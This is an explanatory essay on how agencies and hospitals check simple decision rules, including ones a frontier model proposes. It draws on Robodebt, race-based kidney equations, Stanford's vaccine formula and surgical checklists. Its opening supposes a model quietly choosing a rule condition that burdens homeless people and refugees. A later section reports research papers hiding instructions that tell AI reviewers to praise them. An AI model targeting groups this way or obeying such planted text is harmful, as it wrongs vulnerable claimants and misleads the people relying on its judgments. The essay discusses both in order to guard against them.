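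A choice that takes only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. Choosing between rules A and B at the start takes one bit, but for 160 of every 1,000 claimants it determines whether they are investigated. That is 1,600 people a year if the agency handles 10,000 claims a year. Choosing one condition from the list of 50 takes fewer than six bits. If that condition is a change of address in the past year, it adds a point for most people who have recently been homeless or arrived as refugees. A model could target these people without knowing any of their names, by choosing a condition that they meet more often than other people and that predicts errors well enough to pass the agency's tests. The checklist would then add the point for every new claimant who met the condition until the agency changed the rule.

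## Whether people can check a rule and keep it right

If a checklist unfairly adds a point for every recent change of address, the agency can delete that line once someone with the authority to act notices the problem. Supporters of simple rules count on such corrections. Governments and hospitals have adopted harmful rules that fit in a sentence or on a slide, and correcting them has taken from a few days to more than twenty years. People designed the three rules described here, so these cases test how much a readable rule helps, whoever wrote it.

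### Income averaging in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The benefits agency took a person's total pay from tax records, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, and the person did not explain the difference, the agency demanded money back.

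The law bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then claim benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 in pay averages A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the agency would conclude from that average that it had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would owe A$2,860, although she had received the right amount.

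A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would assess income as before.

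The people who supposedly owed debts could not see the rule either. Some logged on and correctly confirmed their annual pay, but the agency did not warn them that it would average that figure and raise a debt. Many others never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the agency could have expected to average the incomes of most of the rest. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, while the plan for the new scheme was 866,857 reviews for its first three tax years.

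By the end of 2016 people were publicly criticizing the averaging. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. The government stopped relying on averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful, nearly five years after the first warning. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government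 at more than A$2.4 billion.

The rule's simplicity did make the mistake easier to fix. Once the government accepted that averaging was wrong, it could cancel every debt that relied on that method. If a model had judged each file, the agency would have struggled to work out which debts depended on the same mistake.

### Race in kidney equations

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, and facts such as age and sex to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. An equation that Levey and colleagues published in 1999 raised the estimate by 18% if the patient was Black. A shorter version that became standard raised it by 21%, and its 2009 replacement by 16%. The researchers included race because Black participants in their studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

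Anyone could read the equations in medical journals, and many laboratories printed separate results for Black patients and everyone else. The adjustment for race could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20. If a patient's estimate would otherwise be 18 and he is recorded as Black, the 2009 equation multiplies it by 1.16, which gives about 21. He then can't start building up waiting time until his kidneys get worse.

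In 2021, 22 years after the first equation, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new one that did not use race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list the next year. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black patients who should have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received an average of two years' credit.

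The correction took so long partly because specialists disagreed about whether there was a mistake to correct. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, tested both versions against direct measurements in 2021. The 2009 equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and by 0.5 units in other patients. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 units in other patients. Doctors therefore had to decide which errors were worse. They could focus the argument on a single number because the equation was readable, but it had been just as readable during the two decades before it was corrected.

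### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had about 5,000 doses of the first Covid-19 vaccine for its staff. A formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on age, state guidelines and how common the virus was in the employee's job and department. Only seven of the roughly 1,300 residents and fellows made the first list, though many of these doctors in training were treating Covid patients. The list included some senior doctors who had been working from home.

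The formula gave extra points to people over 65 or under 25, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), so a 30-year-old resident did not get them. Stanford Medicine had promised in its *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) to focus first on staff caring for the sickest patients, and a group that included ethicists had drawn up the principles. One department head later explained that most residents would have been among the first 10,000 people vaccinated. Leaders had not realised that a score that looked reasonable with that cut-off would indefensibly leave almost all residents out of the first 5,000.

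Residents had not seen how the formula worked. Their representatives wrote that leaders had known about the error by Tuesday 15 December. The chief medical officer said that draft lists had been sent out as final and that corrections began on Thursday. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated and department heads were choosing who went first.

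Stanford's residents worked in the same buildings as the people put ahead of them, so they could compare their treatment and knew whom to confront. Most people who got a Robodebt letter saw only their own debt, and many had little money or time to fight it. These differences probably affected how quickly each mistake was corrected more than the form of the rule did.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people notice mistakes

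In Ross and Brodwin's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020), the epidemiologist Andrew Beam suggested that Stanford's developers may have trusted the formula because they understood each factor in it. Experiments provide some evidence that understanding a model can make people less alert to its mistakes.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two facts or eight. Some participants could see how it weighed them, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were identical, so any difference in how people responded came from what they could see.

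People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them, and seeing the workings made people worse at correcting large mistakes, such as a price that was much too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from how odd the apartment was. The disadvantage largely disappeared in a later experiment, when the researchers pointed out the unusual features.

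The participants judged one apartment at a time, much as a nurse scores one patient at a time. The experiments did not test experts who spend weeks examining a rule before a hospital adopts it. They therefore give us reason to doubt that staff will catch a rule's mistakes in daily use, but less reason to doubt that experts will catch them beforehand. A hospital could also print known exceptions beside a score, such as recent chemotherapy that the score does not account for.

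### Adopting a checklist and improving results

Even a sound rule may do little good if people use it badly. The best-known evidence concerns the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which lists 19 things for an operating team to confirm, such as the patient's identity and allergies. Unlike AgentScore's checklists, it does not classify patients, but a hospital has to get its staff to use either kind properly.

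Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the surgical checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt the checklist and required them to report how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals, from the three months before adoption and the three months after. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

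One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist is meant to prompt. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and nobody watched the operations to check. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human side of the problem, describes difficulties in putting the checklist into practice. Many Ontario hospitals also had less help introducing it than the eight hospitals in the first study, which had local teams to do so.

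The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and some of its hospitals had a lot of room to improve. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, lists the results by country. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6% at the hospital in the Philippines and from 9.5% to 5.8% at the English one, where the small drop in deaths could have been due to chance.

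Ontario's results don't show that the checklist is useless either, since they are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. In Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, according to a study in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who had not had surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation, but the checklist was only one part of the programme.

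A hospital that adopts a new risk score could repeat Ontario's experience. If it counts only completed forms, it won't learn whether its doctors add up the points correctly, act on the result or help more patients.

### Checking a rule that a model proposed

The failures so far suggest a procedure for an agency or hospital that wants a frontier model to design a rule. Each step is meant to catch a different kind of mistake.

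1. **People set the goal and the permitted facts before they ask the model for a rule.** This catches a rule that pursues the wrong aim. Stanford's designers would have had to choose between preventing deaths, which favours older staff, and preventing infections, which favours those treating Covid patients. A list of permitted facts also keeps the model from deciding for itself whether age or sex may count. The goal should say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, because that determines the cut-off.

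2. **A separate program picks a rule using records the model has never seen.** This catches rules that look accurate because the model had access to the outcomes or tried many versions. The program's pick can also look better than it is through luck, so the agency needs a third set of records to measure its accuracy.

3. **Reviewers compare several equally accurate rules and record why they chose one.** This catches a choice about whom to burden that the model would otherwise make for them. The reviewers need to see which groups each rule flags, and the alternatives should come from a separate program, since a model could offer only unattractive ones. The kidney task force did something similar when it considered 26 ways to estimate kidney function.

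4. **Testers change protected attributes in the records and see whether any decisions change.** This catches direct use of race or sex. With a four-line rule, reading it is usually enough, but the test is essential if a model fills in the answers, because a patient's name might affect how it reads the notes. Testers should also compare false alarms between groups, since changing the entry for race won't expose a line about changes of address.

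5. **Another team rebuilds the rule from its written description and the original records.** This catches coding errors, undefined terms and people left out of the data without explanation. If the two versions disagree about 30 people in 1,000, the teams can read those 30 files. Robodebt's software sometimes counted the same earnings twice because employers' names did not match, which a second team might have found. The team should use a different model or none, though different models can still share mistakes.

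6. **The rule runs silently on new cases before anyone acts on it.** This catches facts that staff can't obtain in time and differences between old records and current cases. Beam said Stanford could have asked staff for their job, age and level of training, and would quickly have seen that almost no residents would get a dose. Suppose a rule flagged 20% of old cases but flags 130 of the first 500 new ones, when about 100 would be expected. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap.

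7. **The rule expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it with new evidence.** This catches rules that survive because nobody has a reason to reopen the question. A review every five years would not have settled the dispute over race in kidney equations, but it would have required someone to defend the adjustment several times before 2021.

No trial has tested the whole procedure, so the case for it rests on failures that individual steps might have prevented. The procedure would also take far more work than having a model propose a rule, which requires only a few dollars' worth of computing. That work is easier to justify for a rule that will affect thousands of people than for one a clinic will use twice a month.

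The procedure would not have stopped Robodebt if officials had hidden the results, as they hid the legal warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. The Australian Government has accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. An agency using the seven steps would need a similar outsider who receives the test results directly and does not benefit from the savings the rule is meant to produce.

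### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

An agency could still rewrite its request to a model until it gets the rule it wants, and then put that rule through every later step. Researchers who use language models to label data can similarly keep changing their instructions until the labels support their theory. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their instructions and analysis using current models, register them publicly with a list of acceptable future models, and then run the study on the first such model released afterwards.

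The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people had written each of 100 scientific reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so any sizeable share of "AI-written" reviews was a false result. In the other, models compared two days of food diaries and judged which had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, and the researchers counted it as a false result if a model chose that day at least 53% of the time.

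Eleven different set-ups sometimes produced false results on one model. With the same set-up, the next model released no longer produced the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven false results disappeared.

In the diary study, 73% of false results disappeared on the next model, but this is weak evidence that deliberately slanted instructions stop working on a new model. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of diaries would get at least 53 right about 31% of the time, so a false result that was pure luck would also disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. The method can still be useful, since removing lucky results is one of its purposes.

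To design rules, an agency could register its request, the facts the rules may use and its selection program, then wait for the next suitable model to be released and have it propose the rules. A manager who had tuned the request to an existing model could no longer be sure of getting the rule they wanted. The delay would be short, since half the waits in the study's period would have been under about ten days. But the method does not protect against biases that successive models share, such as a tendency to use sex and age to predict reoffending.

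A finished rule allows a stronger version of the same idea. The hospital can publish the rule and its test, then run the test on patients who arrive afterward. Nobody can tune the rule to those patients' outcomes, and the hospital doesn't need a new model.

A hospital that uses a model to decide cases can also register its test. Thomas and colleagues found that real effects in the diaries carried over to the next model about as well as they carried over to a repeat run of the same model. The hospital would still have to test each new version before relying on it.

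### When people game a published rule

Publishing a rule helps people check it but also makes cheating easier. Colombia has used a points score to decide which households are poor enough for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. The score is based on factors such as schooling and housing quality, and households below a cut-off qualify. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials received the formula in 1997, unusually many households began to score just below the cut-off and few just above it. The pattern was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were helping people qualify in return for votes.

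Keeping the formula secret would have made it harder to cheat, but the published cut-off helped the researchers find the cheating, because honest scores should not cluster on one side of it. An agency can look for the same pattern in its own scores. It can also visit a random sample of households and base scores on facts that applicants and local officials can't easily change.

People can game a model that decides cases even if they don't know how it works. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI systems to review them favourably. An applicant for benefits could try the same trick, or ask a public model to rewrite an honest application to make them sound as needy as possible. A frontier model might detect contradictions that a points score would miss. But without a cut-off score, the agency couldn't look for suspicious cases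 clustered around it, and would have to look for manipulation in the documents themselves.

### When the population changes

A rule can also become wrong without anyone cheating. EuroSCORE, a European points score published in 1999, estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. When Nashef and colleagues checked it in 2010 on 22,381 patients in 43 countries, it predicted that 5.8% would die, but only 3.9% did. Surgery had become safer, even though patients were older and sicker. A hospital with mediocre results could therefore have looked excellent if judged by the old score. The updated score came out in 2012, 13 years after the original.

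Complex models have the same problem. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021).

A frontier model that decides cases could adapt faster if its instructions or the patient's record described a new disease or treatment. But it is harder to tell why its decisions have changed. If a hospital starts admitting more patients under a fixed score, the cause must be the patients, how staff record the facts, or how doctors use the score. If it starts admitting more on a model's advice, the supplier may also have changed the model. The hospital could keep calculating CURB-65 to help find the cause. If patients' scores stay about the same while the model recommends many more admissions, the hospital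 should rerun the model on old records before opening more beds.
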